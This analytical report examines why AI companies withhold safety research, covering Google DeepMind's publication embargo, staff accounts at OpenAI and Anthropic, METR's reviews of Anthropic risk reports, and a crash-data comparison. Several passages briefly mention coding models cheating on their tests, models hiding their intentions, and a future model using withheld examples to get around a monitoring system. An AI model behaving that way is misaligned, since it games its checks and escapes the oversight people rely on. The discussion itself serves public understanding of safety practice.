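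### Google DeepMind's embargo

Reports of tighter control over publishing go back to at least February 2024. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described how big technology companies had attracted academics for a decade, partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's success, the leading AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research.

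In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors, or that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

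In the two-decision model, a delay lets a company gain from both withholding a result and publishing it. In the earlier example, being the only company with a result was worth 10. If that value would have accrued evenly over a year, a six-month delay secures 5 of it, and the company still gets most of the recruits and reputation when the paper appears. The delay hurts rivals more when the paper contains a safety method, because they may finish training another model without it. How often the company treats safety papers as strategic is not public.

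The part about Gemini's image is more troubling than the embargo, because a company that blocks unflattering comparisons may never release them. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders less than a week before the newspaper's report, but those results didn't compare Gemini with a competitor. Their publication is consistent with the report if the company lets researchers be frank about their methods but is more protective of its products.

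Publication figures can't yet show what effect the rules had. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that all the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition and the company's shift from pure research to building Gemini were among the causes. Their data stop in March 2025, just before the rules became public. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the AI industry as a whole was also withholding key information.

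### What staff say at OpenAI and Anthropic

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished. He thought OpenAI should do more to publish it. By his account, most of the safety work concerned practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, prompt injection and help with biological weapons, and less concerned AI systems that seek power.

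A researcher then working at OpenAI said in an online discussion that the company published most of its research on catastrophic risks, but didn't do much of it. He said the unpublished work was usually practical, because OpenAI gave staff more credit for putting a safeguard into a product than for writing a paper. He had never met resistance to publishing on catastrophic risks, but a former colleague replied that he had met it on several projects. The first researcher accepted that he might have been lucky.

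Others have described restrictions that vary by subject. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, especially for papers that identified a problem without offering a solution. This fits Miles Brundage's complaint when he left. A former member of the team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people said the team could mostly publish what it liked, but OpenAI disbanded it in 2024.

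Accounts from Anthropic are more favourable. One researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally free to publish, and that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

These accounts are few and mostly anonymous, some are second-hand, and current employees have reasons to avoid criticizing their employer. But the accounts agree that even people who felt free to publish left a lot unpublished because nobody had the time or a reason to write it up.

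### What an outside reviewer could read

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give a rare chance to compare a public document with a fuller version. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For the first report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) received drafts with and without the passages Anthropic planned to remove. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that were missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

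Extra information did not always make METR agree with Anthropic. A section of Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that models automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. After reading additional private material, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim, and said so publicly.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

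Leaving out examples of what a monitoring system misses doesn't prove that Anthropic was trying to look better than it was. Those examples could help an attacker, or even a future model, get around the system. They are also embarrassing, so a company could remove them for either reason, and an outsider could not tell which. Anthropic reduced this problem by giving the examples to METR, which could tell readers which way the missing evidence pointed.

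### Reasons for keeping a result private

Lack of time probably explains more unpublished results than any other reason. If five researchers spend a month turning an internal result into a paper, and each costs the company $100,000 a month, the paper costs $500,000, the same as *C*, the cost of release, in the earlier example. Publishing a small improvement to a filter may not bring in that much value in recruits and reputation, so the team moves on. The public loses little from any one of these decisions, but other companies may repeat the same work many times.

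Companies have more commercial reason to hold back safety results that their rivals would most like to have. A coding model that cheats on its tests is both a safety problem and a bad product, so a company that learns how to stop the cheating has good reason to keep the method secret. Research on how people can supervise models that know more than they do is also useful for both safety and products. The method of training models with human feedback came out in 2017, when few people expected to make money from it. A company that discovered something as valuable today would probably think much longer before publishing.

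Companies keep some findings private because publishing them would be dangerous. Delaney and colleagues thought this likely for research on robustness, since attackers can learn what they have to beat from a paper on how a company blocks attacks. Developers also train models on huge amounts of public text, so a paper explaining how researchers caught a model hiding its intentions might help a later model hide them better. Nobody seems to have shown that this happens. Companies can share some dangerous findings privately with each other, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do, but the public still can't check them.

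Fear of embarrassment can lead companies to withhold mediocre research as well as bad results. A company may worry that critics will find its safety work thinner than they expected, and that publishing nothing would protect its reputation better than an honest but unimpressive paper. This motive is hard to document because few managers would put it in writing. The best public evidence for it is the former researchers' accounts of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's experience with the blackmail tests shows why a manager might worry.

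Legal exposure can discourage a company from doing safety research at all, not just from publishing it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company is more likely to lose a negligence case if there is proof it knew about the danger. A court can order the company to hand over internal documents, so leaving a finding unpublished offers only limited protection. A company that cared only about lawsuits would therefore be safest if it never tested for the danger.

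Investigators can also obtain such documents. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. Curi (2026) first reported, in *Scoop*, that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the request also covered safeguards and privacy policies, and that the agency confirmed it was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

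The subpoenas could either encourage or discourage publication. Lawyers may now advise researchers to write less down and publish less. But withholding information did not prevent the investigation. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. If regulators will read the documents anyway, a company may look better for having published the problem first. Strauss and colleagues favour protecting companies from some legal claims when they give researchers data about their products, which would reduce the incentive to withhold information without forcing anyone to publish.

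What a company eventually publishes, and when, can help distinguish these reasons. A company that delays for commercial advantage should publish once rivals catch up. One that fears embarrassment should publish good results quickly and bad ones never. One that lacks time to write up its work should leave small results unpublished, whether or not they are flattering. Google DeepMind's embargo looks like a commercial delay, while its reported caution about comparisons with GPT-4 looks like fear of embarrassment.

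### Crash data as a competitive asset

When customers and regulators reward safety directly, companies may keep safety data to themselves. Self-driving car companies, for example, rarely share records of crashes and near misses, even though these records are some of the most useful data for making the cars safer and every company would benefit from seeing the others'. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of these companies to find out why.

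Sandhaus and colleagues found a reason for car companies to withhold safety data beyond the obvious ones of lawsuits and bad publicity. Their interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private advantage for their company rather than public knowledge that should make all cars safer. The data also cost a lot to collect and prepare, and revealed what a company had learned about making its cars safer. Even teams within the same company did not always share their data freely.

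In the two-decision model, safety knowledge has a high *E* in the self-driving car industry. A company whose cars crash too often can't keep operating them, so the company with the best safety data can expand while others wait. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly been able to sell their models without first proving that they are safe, which makes an exclusive safety method less valuable and easier to give away.

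If customers and governments demanded safer AI more strongly, companies might have more reason to pay for safety research, but also more reason to keep the results private. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents avoid part of this problem. But an incident report describes what went wrong, and rivals would still have to find the solution themselves.

Twelve interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and the comparison with AI is imperfect. Crash records describe a company's own vehicles on particular roads, whereas a method for training safer language models may work for every developer. The method is therefore more useful to rivals, and a company would lose more by sharing it if customers began to choose models mainly on safety.

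### What the counts leave out

Nobody outside a company knows how many safety projects it finishes. Two companies might each publish 20 papers in a year, one after completing 25 projects and the other after completing 200. Their publication records would look the same, although the first shares 80% of its work and the second 10%. Outsiders also can't tell why a topic has few papers. Companies may have ignored it, tried it and failed, or succeeded and not published the results.

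Which results a company withholds matters even more than how many. If a company runs 20 safety tests, passes 15 and publishes only those, readers see a 100% pass rate when the true rate is 75%. Publishing more papers selected this way would make readers more confident without making them better informed. Counting publications also gives a two-page blog post the same weight as a three-year project, and it doesn't show whether the company used the results when it built its next model.

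Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials, because companies could publish the successes and withhold the failures. Many countries now require researchers to register a trial before it starts, so outsiders can see which trials never produced a public result. AI companies have no such register for safety research. A register could list the tests a company planned to run on a model and note which results it later published, without revealing any methods. Outsiders could then calculate how many of the planned tests had no published results.
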